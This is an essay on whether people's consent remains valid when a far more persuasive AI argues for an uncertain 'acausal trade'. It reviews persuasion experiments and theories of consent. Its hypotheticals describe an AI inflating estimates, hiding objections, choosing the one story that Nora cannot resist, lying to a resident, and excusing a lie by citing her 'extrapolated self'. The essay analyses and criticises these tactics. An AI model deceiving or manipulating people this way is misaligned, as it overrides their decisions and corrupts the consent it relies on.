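Nora's decision about the trade depends on her values as well as on facts, and researchers have recently begun to test whether AI can change people's values. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some rules hold whatever the consequences, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Each version strengthened the leaning it argued for without changing the other. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leanings and 0.98 in utilitarian ones. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Memory may explain some of this, because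 people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, but in a second experiment the shifts also affected people's views on social and political policies.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study in which 53 people rated how immoral various acts were. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts they had rated above the midpoint of the scale and for strictness on acts they had rated below it. People's ratings moved in the chatbot's direction, and the shift was still present two weeks later. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, some of the shift could be regression to the mean, though the researchers report checks against that. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing or likeable than a neutral one, and the researchers conclude from this that they didn't notice the attempt to influence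 them. That is weak evidence, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like whoever is making it.

People may also treat reasons differently when the subject is moral. In one experiment in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), an AI defended its advice on everyday dilemmas with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, though absurd ones may have been less persuasive. So Nora might accept the AI's estimate of *p* − *q* because of its argument, but accept that music for strangers is worth making because the AI said so.

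### From a change of opinion to a large, strange deal

An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people changed sides. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one in ten people in Canadian and Polish experiments switched the party or candidate they said they would vote for. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking to an AI also changed behaviour, making people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the kinds of conversation that changed opinions most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most, so a shift on a rating scale is a poor guide to who would accept a deal. People who sign a petition also give up almost nothing, whereas the trade takes 5% of a community's resources.

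The strangeness of acausal trade could make people easier or harder to persuade. Someone who has never heard of it has no settled opinion to defend, which makes them easier to persuade. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested students on puzzles in physics, probability and logic, and had GPT-4.5 argue against their answers. On the questions the students were least sure about, it changed their answers 79% of the time. But people might be more careful when an AI asks them to give up something valuable for a reason they find bizarre. None of these experiments had high enough stakes to test this.

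Jones and his colleagues also show why missing feedback matters. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a reliable AI 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Students who never learned the answers couldn't tell good advisers from bad ones. They followed an always-wrong AI 48% of the time and an always-right one 38% of the time. People deciding on an acausal trade are in the same position, because they will never learn whether the advice they got was right.

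The timing of a decision also matters. If Nora says yes at the end of a conversation and the AI commits the resources that afternoon, an opinion that might have faded within months could bind her for years. Fading doesn't show that the opinion was wrong, because people forget good arguments too. But if she still agreed months later, without another conversation, there would be more reason to think the view was her own.

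One experiment suggests that AI has little influence outside openly persuasive conversations. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone to have such a conversation. But the AI in the trade has to explain the deal to everyone and ask for a decision, so the larger figure is more relevant to Nora.

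No experiment has tested months of teaching by an AI far more capable than its students. Hackenburg and his colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points to its effect on opinion, and there may be limits to how far any persuader can change someone's mind. The evidence doesn't show that any AI could persuade all 500 people, but it does show that people often can't tell when a persuader is misleading them. That is reason enough to ask what their consent would be worth if an AI could persuade them all.

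### Doctors and patients

Most people think a patient can validly consent to surgery after an honest explanation, even though the surgeon knows far more, could win almost any argument about the operation, and can often predict that the patient will agree. If a large advantage in knowledge were enough to taint consent, hardly anyone could consent to surgery. People already trust AI advisers at least as readily as human ones. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65% of the time. One could argue that Nora should be able to rely on the AI as a patient relies on a surgeon.

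But the patient knows more than the surgeon about what matters to her. Suppose an operation would probably cure a violinist's pain but might leave her with less feeling in one hand. The surgeon can tell her how likely that is, but she knows what playing means to her, and the decision depends on both. In Nora's case, the AI knows more about decision theory and also claims to know what she would want after years of reflection. If she defers to it on both, she contributes very little to the decision.

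Another difference is that a surgeon's training is mostly in surgery, so it makes the operation safer without giving the surgeon much extra power to talk people into operations they don't need. An AI that knows a great deal about distant civilizations can give more reliable advice about them, but it may know just as much about Nora, which would make it easier to get her agreement whether or not the advice is reliable.

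Medicine isn't a perfect standard. Frightened patients agree to things they barely understand, and doctors sometimes steer them. People put up with this partly because illness can't wait, whereas the trade can. Still, the comparison suggests that being much more capable than someone doesn't by itself taint their consent. Whether it does depends on what the advantage enables the persuader to do.

### Flaws, counterarguments and control of the outcome

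Nora may be unable to spot a flaw in what the AI tells her. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly people felt the persuader had made things up. In Jones's experiment, the students who noticed that their adviser was often wrong still couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. The AI's greater ability makes Nora depend on a friend who knows the subject, but it needn't invalidate her consent if she has such a friend and the AI is honest.

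She may also be unable to think of counterarguments, which is a separate problem because a flawless argument can still be outweighed by something it leaves out. The AI in the debating study wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, and under those limits it did no better than the debaters they had coached. The researchers suggest that its long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to question what it said.

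Some of the advantage comes from the listeners' behaviour. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people believe that an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it. An AI that wrote short messages, waited for answers and sometimes conceded a point would probably get more objections from Nora. Even then, it might have a good reply to every objection she could think of, in which case she would lose every exchange whether or not the trade was a good one.

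The most serious advantage is being able to choose the outcome. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a deontological or a utilitarian AI, and the assignment changed which way their moral views moved. Persuasion also worked in both directions in the conspiracy experiments. By contrast, a mathematics teacher about to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers can predict that her whole class will accept it, but she hasn't chosen that outcome, because she couldn't have convinced them that the number is finite. If the AI could have got Nora either to accept or to refuse the trade, her answer depends on which outcome the AI chose, even if every sentence it used was true.

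One might reply that an AI able to talk Nora into anything may not use that power. A charming friend with the same ability may simply explain a plan and leave the decision to her. The AI might likewise choose the explanation she understands best, without considering which answer it will lead to. If so, she has less to complain about. But her yes would look the same either way, so nobody could tell from her answer alone which kind of AI produced it.

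### What a yes proves

Suppose it is an even bet whether Nora's extrapolated self endorses the deal. An AI persuader can bring 90% of people whose extrapolated selves endorse it to say yes, along with 30% of everyone else. If Nora says yes, Bayes' rule gives:

P(endorses | yes) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75

Her agreement has raised the probability from 50% to 75%. Now suppose a stronger persuader can bring 99% of endorsers and 90% of everyone else to agree:

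P(endorses | yes) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.495 / 0.945 ≈ 0.52

Her agreement now tells us almost nothing about whether her extrapolated self would agree. The stronger persuader is better at convincing both people whose extrapolated selves would agree and people whose extrapolated selves would refuse, but most of its improvement is with the second group. If we start from even odds, the odds that her extrapolated self would agree, given that she has, equal the persuader's success rate with the first group divided by its success rate with the second. That ratio has fallen from 3 to 1.1.

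A refusal is slightly stronger evidence against the deal when the persuader is more capable. The probability that Nora's extrapolated self endorses the deal falls to 12.5% if she turns down the weaker persuader and to about 9% if she turns down the stronger one. But hardly anyone turns down the stronger one. When the deal is wrong for someone, asking for consent prevents the mistake 70% of the time with the weaker persuader and 10% of the time with the stronger one.

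The effect is easy to miss when people count only total acceptances. Suppose the forecast for the 1,000 people is correct, and each persuader talks to all 700 who refuse now, including the 200 it ought to leave alone. The weaker persuader convinces 450 of the 500 endorsers and 60 of the 200 others, for a total of 510. The stronger one convinces 495 and 180, for a total of 675. The stronger persuader gets three times as many people to agree to something their extrapolated selves would reject, even though its higher total looks like a bigger mandate.

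An AI might answer that the odds aren't even to begin with, because it approaches only people it predicts would endorse the deal. Suppose such predictions are right 90% of the time. A yes to the weaker persuader raises the probability that Nora would endorse the deal from 90% to about 96%, while a yes to the stronger one raises it to less than 91%. Nora's answer to the stronger persuader therefore adds almost nothing to the AI's own forecast.

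Two of the experiments provide real figures for the same calculation. In both, the persuader argued for the right answer about half the time. In the table, agreeing with the persuader counts as a yes. The two hypothetical persuaders are right when the person's extrapolated self endorses the deal.

| Persuader | People agree when it is right | People agree when it is wrong | Chance it is right if someone agrees |
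|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker hypothetical AI | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Stronger hypothetical AI | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Paid humans (Liu and colleagues) | 85% | 35% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | 89% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 (Jones and colleagues) | 76% | 82% | 48% |

In the quiz, Claude got more agreement than the human persuaders, but that agreement was slightly weaker evidence that the persuader was right. People who took the quiz alone were right about 70% of the time, so talking to Claude made their answers, if anything, slightly less reliable. The figures for GPT-4.5 come from the questions students were least sure about. The difference between 76% and 82% could easily be due to chance, but on those questions a student's agreement was no evidence that the AI was right.

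These calculations concern only what a person's agreement proves about their extrapolated self. Consent can also give permission without proving anything, as when someone agrees to a haircut that everyone knows they'll regret. But an AI that cites people's agreement as a sign that it was right about them needs that agreement to be evidence.

### Whether truth is easier to argue for

The stronger persuader in the example convinces 90% of the people it is wrong about. A defender of AI persuasion could call this unrealistic. They could argue that greater skill should help most when the persuader is right, because bad arguments have flaws that people can find. Suppose the stronger AI convinced 99% of endorsers but only 10% of everyone else. A yes would then raise the probability that someone is an endorser from 50% to about 91%. With the same 99% rate among endorsers, a yes to the stronger AI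 would be more informative than a yes to the weaker one as long as the stronger AI convinced fewer than 33% of the people it was wrong about.

The quiz gives this reply some support. People were about twice as likely to go along with Claude when it was right. As the quiz went on, they became more resistant to its wrong answers, but not significantly more resistant to its right ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) similarly suggests that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, the quiz takers already knew some of the answers, which made the truth easier to argue for than it would be with acausal trade. Claude's advantage over the human persuaders was also larger when it argued for wrong answers (10 points) than for right ones (3 points). This may be partly because the humans already succeeded 85% of the time with right answers, which left little room for improvement.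 Jones and his colleagues found that arguing for the truth helped only when people were already very confident, and few people are confident about distant civilizations.

The experiments in which an AI argued for or against conspiracy theories are harder to interpret, because the average effects were about the same in each direction even though almost all the theories were false. But in the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, and only 7% did when it argued in favour. Someone who started from even odds about which side was right, and then saw a shift that large, should think it about 70% likely that the AI had argued for the truth. A large change of mind may therefore be better evidence than a slight one, though the trade needs only a change from just under the threshold to just over it.

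Costello and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It was then about as good as before at arguing against conspiracy theories, lowering belief by 11 points, but it raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them. In some conversations it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. So a persuader that has to be honest may be better at arguing for true claims than false ones. But the AI still raised belief in the theories, and it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

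In all these cases the researchers could look up the right answer, but nobody can look up what Nora's extrapolated self would endorse. The moral experiments are closer to her situation, and in those each AI moved people towards its own side. Her existing commitments might affect persuasion as the truth does in a quiz, so it should be easier to argue her into something that fits her love of forests than into something that doesn't. None of these experiments tested that.

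To support the defender's reply, researchers would have to let the same models argue both sides of questions that people can't check, without telling people afterwards which side was right, and compare weaker models with stronger ones. The ratio of how often people agree when the persuader is right to how often they agree when it is wrong would have to stay the same or rise as models become more capable. Agreeing more often when the persuader is right isn't enough, because people already did that with Claude in the quiz. For a question like the trade, researchers would need a stand-in for the extrapolated self, such as the conclusions of people with similar starting views who had spent a year studying the arguments with teachers from both sides. If stronger models could easily lead newcomers to those conclusions but struggled to lead them to any others, a person's yes to a very capable AI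 could be good evidence of what their extrapolated self would endorse after all.

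## Judging whether the resulting consent is valid

Nora's yes could give the AI permission to go ahead even if it is poor evidence of what her extrapolated self would endorse, since people can authorize choices that are bad for them. Valid consent permits what would otherwise wrong the person who gives it, so if Nora's consent is valid, she has no complaint when the AI commits the resources. If her consent is invalid, the AI wrongs her by acting on it, even though she said yes.

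### The conditions of valid consent

Doctors and medical researchers have had to decide in practice when consent is valid. *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) lists five conditions. The person must be able to decide autonomously, whoever asks must disclose certain information, the person must understand certain facts, the decision must be voluntary, and the person must indicate consent.

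Even the simplest of these can fail. If someone asks a friend for a favour just as a loud train passes, the friend may nod politely without having heard the request. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, use this example and that of a patient who seems confused after a head injury to show that people sometimes have a duty to check. The doctor should assess the patient's capacity before accepting his agreement to a risky treatment, even if that takes hours. Nora is a competent adult, but she could be exhausted or newly bereaved when she says yes. An AI that can predict her reactions in detail can probably tell when she is, so it has less excuse than a doctor for accepting her answer anyway.

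### What the AI must disclose

Bromwich and Millum distinguish what the person asking for consent must disclose from what the person giving it must understand. A doctor can explain everything to a patient who understands none of it, and a patient who is a surgeon can understand an operation that her doctor explained badly.

They draw the distinction to answer the philosopher Tom Dougherty, who argued in 2013 that people waive only the rights they intend to waive. On his view, people haven't agreed to what happens if they would object to any feature of it. In one of his examples, Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that Stalin once owned the skis, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney's consent is invalid, although he thinks Candace's ignorance excuses her.

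Bromwich and Millum reply that this would invalidate far too much consent. Two people who have sex after a first date almost certainly don't know some fact about each other that would have put one of them off. On Dougherty's view, they ought to spend at least an hour going through possible deal breakers first. His view also implies that people who regret a choice because it felt worse than they expected never validly consented to it.

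Suppose Nora agrees to an acausal trade after the AI gives her its honest estimate of *p* − *q*, but there are no distant civilizations. By Dougherty's reasoning, her consent is invalid because she would have refused if she had known that. Neither she nor the AI will ever find out, so on this view nobody could ever establish that anyone had validly consented to an acausal trade.

Bromwich and Millum think deception invalidates consent because the deceiver illegitimately controls the decision. Suppose Yadira wants $50 from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him online or, knowing that he worries about refugees, say she is collecting for refugee children and keep the money. Either way, she controls what he does with his money. But Candace knows no more about the skis than Courtney does, so she can't control Courtney's decision by hiding their history.

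On this account, Nora's consent is still valid if it rests on an honest mistake about *p* − *q*, but not if a deliberately inflated figure won her over. Omissions can also invalidate consent. A doctor who lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one deceives the patient without lying, because the list appears to be complete. An AI does much the same if it teaches Nora a course on the trade but omits causal decision theory because it expects her to refuse if she hears about it. The omission that Breakey criticised as disrespectful may therefore also mean the AI lacks permission.

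Mandava and Millum require researchers to disclose at least what they have good reason to think may decide a person's answer. This demands more of an AI that is good at predicting people. Candace had no reason to think that Courtney cared who had owned the skis. But if the AI predicts that one man would refuse the trade if he realised that the distant people might use the music in worship, it has to tell him about that possibility, even if nobody else would care. An AI might try to avoid this duty by not making such predictions, but that would look bad if it still made them to choose its arguments.

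### What a person must understand

Mandava and Millum say that people must at least know what they are consenting to. In their example, Bill tells Anne that his bike is in perfect shape, and she pays him $100 for it. On her first ride, the brakes fail and part of the gearing falls off. Bill knew that the bike was faulty and that Anne thought it worked. Nora would be in Anne's position if the AI knew she was accepting the trade because she expected pictures of the distant forests, and said nothing.

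Nora should know that the deal spends 5% of the community's resources on things she may not value. She should also know that nobody will ever learn whether anyone else did the same, that the benefit rests on an estimate, and that some well-informed people reject the reasoning. She needs to know whether the community can withdraw later. Most adults could grasp all this in an afternoon. They don't have to work through the decision theory, just as patients don't have to know how an anaesthetic works.

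One could object that an anaesthetic is only a means to the operation, whereas the link between the two groups' choices is what makes the deal a trade instead of a gift. Someone who thinks the community will pay distant people to plant forests has misunderstood what she is agreeing to. Nora must therefore understand at least that making the music won't cause anyone to plant anything, and that the AI regards the community's choice as evidence of what similar strangers will do. She can understand this without being able to judge whether the AI is right.

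### Consent on trust

If Nora can't judge the argument, she could still agree because she trusts the AI. Mandava and Millum consider trust a good shortcut when it is warranted. They describe the Navrongo Health Research Centre in northern Ghana, whose neighbours believe it has always brought them better health and readily join its studies. A new researcher there might stress his affiliation when he recruits people. He is helping them to decide well if his study resembles the centre's usual work, but if he has designed it mainly to further his career, he is manipulating them, because their reasons for trusting the centre don't apply to it.

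The AI's motives may be better than the careerist's, but its good record of running farms and clinics gives people little reason to trust its judgement of distant civilizations. Someone who understands this and still says, "I can't follow the argument, but I'll rely on you," knows what she is doing. Her decision may be unwise, but it is hard to say which condition of valid consent it fails.

### Manipulation that may leave consent valid

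Mandava and Millum sort ways of influencing a decision by whether they respect the person's autonomy, and ask which ones invalidate consent. The table applies their categories to Nora.

| Influence | Mandava and Millum's example | An equivalent for Nora | Respects autonomy? | Can the consent be valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Pointing out that a ten-mile run would help a friend train for a marathon | Showing her how the trade could lead to more forests | Yes | Yes |
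| Offer | Paying someone $20 to wash a car | Promising to replant a local wood if she accepts | Yes | Yes |
| Deceptive manipulation | Selling a broken bike as a sound one | Inflating *p* − *q* | No | No |
| Motivational manipulation | Handing a passer-by a flower, then asking for a donation | Telling her the gardener story | No | Yes |
| Circumstantial manipulation | Going out to dinner and deliberately "forgetting" one's wallet | Inviting her to a meeting under a false pretext and asking her there, in front of neighbours who have accepted | No | Yes |
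| Coercion | Demanding money at gunpoint | Threatening to cut off her heating | No | No, if she has no reasonable alternative |

In motivational manipulation, someone gets a person to act on a desire that the person would, on reflection, reject as a reason for the act. In circumstantial manipulation, someone wrongfully changes a person's situation so that agreeing becomes the most reasonable thing to do. Mandava and Millum think both are always wrong to some extent but that neither invalidates consent. They judge whether a decision is voluntary by a test taken from coercion, where a threat invalidates consent if it leaves no reasonable alternative, so that we would no longer hold the person responsible for giving in. A cashier who empties the till for an armed robber meets this test and has done nothing wrong. A woman who gives a man money because he handed her a flower and refusing felt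 awkward has still validly consented, since she knows what he wants and what the money is for, and she can walk away.

This is a fairly lenient view. Many medical ethicists hold that manipulation undermines consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp argue that only some manipulation controls people enough to invalidate their consent. Mandava and Millum object that this gives no way to tell which manipulation does.

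When manipulation leaves consent valid, Mandava and Millum allow it only if the result is valuable enough and no method that is less objectionable would work. Dr. Khan, for example, is struggling to recruit patients for a trial of a blood pressure drug. A colleague advises him to put on his white coat, make patients wait and ask them from behind his desk, because patients don't like saying no to doctors. Their consent would be valid, but the trial isn't important enough to justify the tactic. If it offered patients great benefits, describing those benefits plainly would probably be enough to recruit them.

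Researchers in northern Ghana can't work without a chief's permission, and some people may join a study simply because they feel they must respect his wishes. Mandava and Millum would count that as manipulation, but they think an important enough study could justify it because the researchers have no other way to proceed.

The gardener story fails the test. Nora would probably reject pity for an imaginary gardener as a reason to spend the community's resources, even if she came to favour the trade. The AI could instead have taught her the argument honestly. It might reply that months of teaching are impractical, but it would still have to show that the trade is important enough. Mandava and Millum set a very high standard when the direct benefits are uncertain, and the benefits of an acausal trade are extremely uncertain.

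By their reasoning, the AI was wrong to tell the story, but Nora's consent is valid. Millum's later paper with Bromwich gives a reason to doubt this. They argue that deceivers invalidate consent because they know what will decide someone's choice and use it illegitimately to get the answer they want. The AI did something very similar when it compared thousands of stories to find one that would work on Nora. For threats, however, Bromwich and Millum ask what a person could reasonably be expected to resist, and most people can resist a story. Whether Nora's consent is valid therefore depends on whether the gardener story is more like a lie or a weak threat. A man who hands everyone the same flower and gets many refusals exerts weak pressure, but the AI looked for something that Nora in particular couldn't resist. That seems closer to Yadira's use of Dashawn's concern for refugees. Nora's consent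 is at best doubtful, and the AI shouldn't act on it.

### Wrongful persuasion and invalid consent

If the AI explains the trade honestly and Nora accepts, it has done nothing wrong and her consent is valid. If it persuades her with a false figure, it has acted wrongly and her consent is invalid. But bad conduct and invalid consent don't always go together.

A persuader can act wrongly and still get valid consent, as Dr. Khan would. This can also happen when a lie makes no difference. Suppose Omar, a neighbour of Nora's, has taken the whole course and decided to accept. Just before he answers, the AI tells him falsely that nearly everyone else has said yes. Omar doesn't care what other people think, and he accepts as he had planned. The AI interfered with his decision, and Bromwich and Millum consider such interference wrong even when it fails. But the lie didn't control his decision, so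 his consent is valid.

An AI shouldn't be able to use this defence too easily. It presumably lied because it thought the lie might matter, and Omar may not know himself whether it did. If the AI told him two lies, either of which would have been enough to persuade him, taking away just one would have made no difference, but his consent would still have depended on deception. A judge should ask whether he would have agreed if the AI had told him no lies.

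Consent can also be invalid even when the persuader has done nothing wrong. Suppose Ruth accepts the trade because she thinks the AI will move her to a worse house if she refuses. The AI has never suggested this and has no reason to suspect that she believes it. Dougherty (2020) argues in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* that consent is invalid if people give it because they believe, or even suspect, that they would suffer an illegitimate penalty for refusing. On this principle, Ruth's consent would be invalid. He reasons that an imagined penalty can be as coercive as a real one, since someone who dances at gunpoint is equally coerced whether or not the gun is loaded.

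Dougherty admits that this is hard on someone who acts in good faith and turns out to have lacked permission. His principle covers only penalties that would wrong the person. A coach may tell a player to take a steroid test or leave the team, and the player's consent to the test is still valid. Likewise, Ruth's consent would be valid if she feared only missing out on the benefits of the trade. But an AI that controls everyone's housing and heating should expect some people to worry about what it will do if they refuse. Because it has good reason to check for this worry, it will rarely be as innocent as the AI in Ruth's case.

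### Whether the extrapolated self's approval can excuse a lie

Suppose the AI lies to Nora, and she accepts the trade because of the lie. When she finds out, the AI says she is in the same position as Omar. It argues that her extrapolated self would have accepted the trade, so she would have agreed anyway.

But Omar would have agreed that same afternoon, with the beliefs and values he had, if the AI had kept quiet. Nora would have refused without the lie, and her extrapolated self would accept only after changes that haven't happened. Bromwich and Millum consider a similar excuse from a married man who has told a woman he is single. The next morning he tells her that she wouldn't have minded if her life had gone slightly differently. She could fairly answer that he had deceived her in this life. Appealing to Nora's extrapolated self, which differs from her in many ways, is no better an excuse.

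A more sophisticated version of the excuse draws on one of Bromwich and Millum's objections to Dougherty. Riya might sleep with Owen if she knew nothing about his taste in television. She might also sleep with him if she knew everything about him, because his habit of standing up to bullies would make up for the programmes he watches. She would refuse only if she knew what he watches but not that he stands up to bullies. Bromwich and Millum ask why it should matter that she would refuse in that half-informed state.

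The AI might see Nora's case in the same way. She would accept the trade if she had never heard of causal decision theory, and would accept it again after years of study, but would refuse if she heard the objection today. The AI could claim that hiding the objection only spares her a temporary change of mind. On Bromwich and Millum's account, however, validity depends on what the AI knew would decide her answer and what it did with that knowledge. If it hid the objection because she would have refused, it controlled her decision, even if she would have accepted after years of study. It could instead have given her the objection together with its best reply. If she still refused, the AI would know that she needed more time to come around than it had hoped.

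### What ordinary people count as consent

Philosophers and lawyers mostly agree that deceiving someone about a condition of their agreement invalidates their consent, though many make exceptions for sex. Many other people disagree. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) gave Americans short stories in which someone gets another person to agree by lying about something that would have made them refuse. In one, Marvin would refuse ankle surgery if he had to pay for it, and his doctor falsely tells him that his insurance will cover it. Sommers asked 97 people to rate from 0 to 100 whether Marvin had consented. The average rating was 67, and 35% gave the maximum. The average was 73 when a researcher lied to a volunteer about the purpose of a study, and 77 when a woman who refused to sleep with married men slept with one who had lied to her about being married. People weren't excusing that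 man, since they strongly disliked him and rated the wrongness of his behaviour at 85.

Perhaps they meant only that the person had said yes. To test this, Sommers had people judge a surgeon who performs an extra operation while a patient is under anaesthetic. The average consent rating was 8 when the patient had refused the operation and 42 when the surgeon had lied about the insurance to get her to agree. People also thought he deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes when he had lied than when she had refused. Sommers also compared a woman who agreed to sex because a man had lied about being married with one who agreed because he had threatened to reveal her secret. The woman said yes in both cases, but the average rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat.

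Some lies did undermine consent in people's eyes. One story in an experiment with 604 people was about Brett, who lets a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to do something useful. In one version, the professor lies about whether the students will learn anything. In the other, he says he will examine Brett's abdomen and examines his ears instead. People thought the first lie mattered more to Brett, but that the second undermined his consent more. Sommers concludes that people judge consent by whether a lie concerns the essence of the act. It is hard to say what belongs to the essence, though. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, tried two ways of measuring it from how people describe actions, and only one predicted their judgements about consent.

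This suggests that most people would say Nora hadn't consented to the trade if the AI had falsely told her the resources were going to a local hospital. They might well say she had consented if it had overstated *p* − *q*, which is the lie an overeager AI is more likely to tell. Ordinary people might therefore accept consent as valid when Bromwich and Millum would reject it.

They might also treat her consent as valid even if she had barely thought about it. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, compared three versions of a story in which Marvin consents to surgery. He either weighs the decision carefully, could do so but agrees without a moment's thought, or is incapable of weighing it. Across this story and similar ones about sex and police searches, the 364 participants were less likely to judge consent valid when the person lacked the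 capacity to decide autonomously, but whether a capable person had used that capacity made no difference.

People outside the United States also distinguish a wrongful lie from an invalid agreement. In *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska asked 832 German students and 885 people in Germany, Italy and the United States about common lies in negotiations. Respondents were generally more likely to call a lie immoral than to think the deceived party should be able to cancel the contract because of it.

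Sommers notes that surveys show what people think about consent, not what is right. Her participants were also judging brief stories about strangers, and might feel differently if someone had lied to them. But she warns that people who share the common view may not complain when someone deceives them, because they think they gave up their rights by agreeing. Paperwork could make this worse. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) found in four studies that fine print harmed consumers who discovered that a seller had deceived them, even though they hadn't read it when they signed. If the AI had people sign a long statement before the trade, a lack of complaints afterwards would be poor evidence that their consent was valid.

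### Degrees of taint

Consent might also be partly valid. Dougherty thinks we should recognise consent that makes an action less seriously wrong without making it permissible. This is appealing when someone gives in to slight pressure, because acting on their agreement seems worse than acting on free consent but not as bad as ignoring a refusal. One could describe Nora's response to the gardener story this way.

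Whether this also applies to lies is more controversial. The philosopher Neil Manson distinguishes strong deal breakers from weak ones. A deal breaker is weak if the person would not have minded it if things had been slightly different, and Manson thinks lying about it leaves consent valid. Bromwich and Millum reply that a liar only needs to change the person's decision, and has just as much control over someone who was nearly indifferent. They accept that threats vary in strength because some are easier to resist than others, but people can't resist a lie they don't know about.

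People seem to have disagreed about whether the deceived surgical patient had consented, instead of agreeing that she had partially consented. The average rating was 42 on a 100-point scale, and the standard deviation was about 43. The highest standard deviation possible with that average is about 49, so most people must have given ratings near one end of the scale or the other.

Even if consent can be partly valid, the AI can't make up for the defect by scaling down the deal. Half-valid consent to spending 5% of the resources isn't valid consent to spending 2.5%, and 100 half-valid yeses don't add up to 50 valid ones. How valid the consent is affects how badly the AI wrongs people if it goes ahead, and perhaps what it owes them afterwards.

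### Repairing tainted consent

If the AI finds that it got Nora's consent improperly, it can't make that consent valid afterward. Bromwich and Millum argue that a past decision doesn't become less controlled when the person later feels differently about it. The AI can only ask her to decide again, and if her new consent is valid, it gives permission from then on. What has to happen before she decides again depends on what went wrong the first time.

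If the AI deceived her, it has to tell her the truth. It should also help her find other beliefs that rested on the lie, since she may have drawn conclusions from a false figure and not think to question them when the AI corrects it. And it can't take her silence as renewed consent, because she may not realise that the question is open again.

The correction also has to come before the AI acts. In Mandava and Millum's restaurant example, Peter deliberately leaves his wallet at home, then tells his friend John at the end of an expensive dinner that he forgot it. John understands the situation perfectly and pays, but he would never have gone to dinner if he had known Peter's plan. An AI puts the community in John's position if it commits the resources, then admits that it misled everyone and asks whether they want to continue. By then the community may have trained musicians and built concert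 halls, and stopping could leave them worse off than refusing would have. Their agreement might be valid consent to carry on, but it wouldn't show that they would have agreed to start, and it wouldn't excuse the AI for starting without valid consent.

Waiting helps when the problem was a mood or pressure. Nora's pity for the gardener will probably fade, and then she can look at the trade without it. But a week may be too short, since even a brief conversation with an AI can still affect people's opinions a month later. Waiting also doesn't correct a false belief. If the AI gave Nora the wrong figure, she could still believe it ten years later and might have forgotten where she got it.

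If someone like Ruth is afraid to refuse, the AI has to convince her that nothing bad will happen if she does. Telling people that they are free to say no may not be enough. Scholars Strategy Network's research profile *Roseanna Sommers* describes laboratory experiments in which almost everyone who was asked to hand over a phone for a search did so. Reading people a statement of their rights beforehand had little effect. The AI may need to change Ruth's situation, for example by giving up its power over her housing before it asks her again.

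The AI could tell Nora the truth about the gardener, wait six months and then win her over with another irresistible story, so her second yes has to meet the same conditions as the first. Asking again also works best if the first attempt didn't change her values. If months of persuasion have taught her to love the music of strangers for its own sake, she may sincerely say yes again, fully informed and under no pressure.

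## Judging consent when persuasion has changed what people value

Suppose the AI spends a year persuading Nora to love strangers' music for its own sake. She then says yes because she wants the music to exist. She is fully informed, unafraid to refuse, and glad the AI persuaded her.

Nora's agreement seems to pass the usual tests of consent, because most of them take a person's values as given. Mandava and Millum, for instance, would say that the AI manipulated her motives if, on reflection, she would reject the desire that moved her. But she wouldn't reject it, because she now reflects with the values the AI gave her.

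### Preferences that can't support consent

Pettigrew (2026), in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, argues that some preferences can't support fully effective consent because of how people came to have them. In an essay of the same title on the Blog of the APA, he gives the example of a host who offers a guest an ornament because the host always wants other people to have what they want. Normally the guest may take it. But suppose the host grew up in a family that punished every wish for something of one's own. Having unselfish wishes was safer than faking them, because someone who is faking may slip up. The host's generosity is now sincere, and the host endorses it on reflection. Pettigrew still thinks the guest would do wrong by taking the ornament, though perhaps less wrong than if the host had never offered it.

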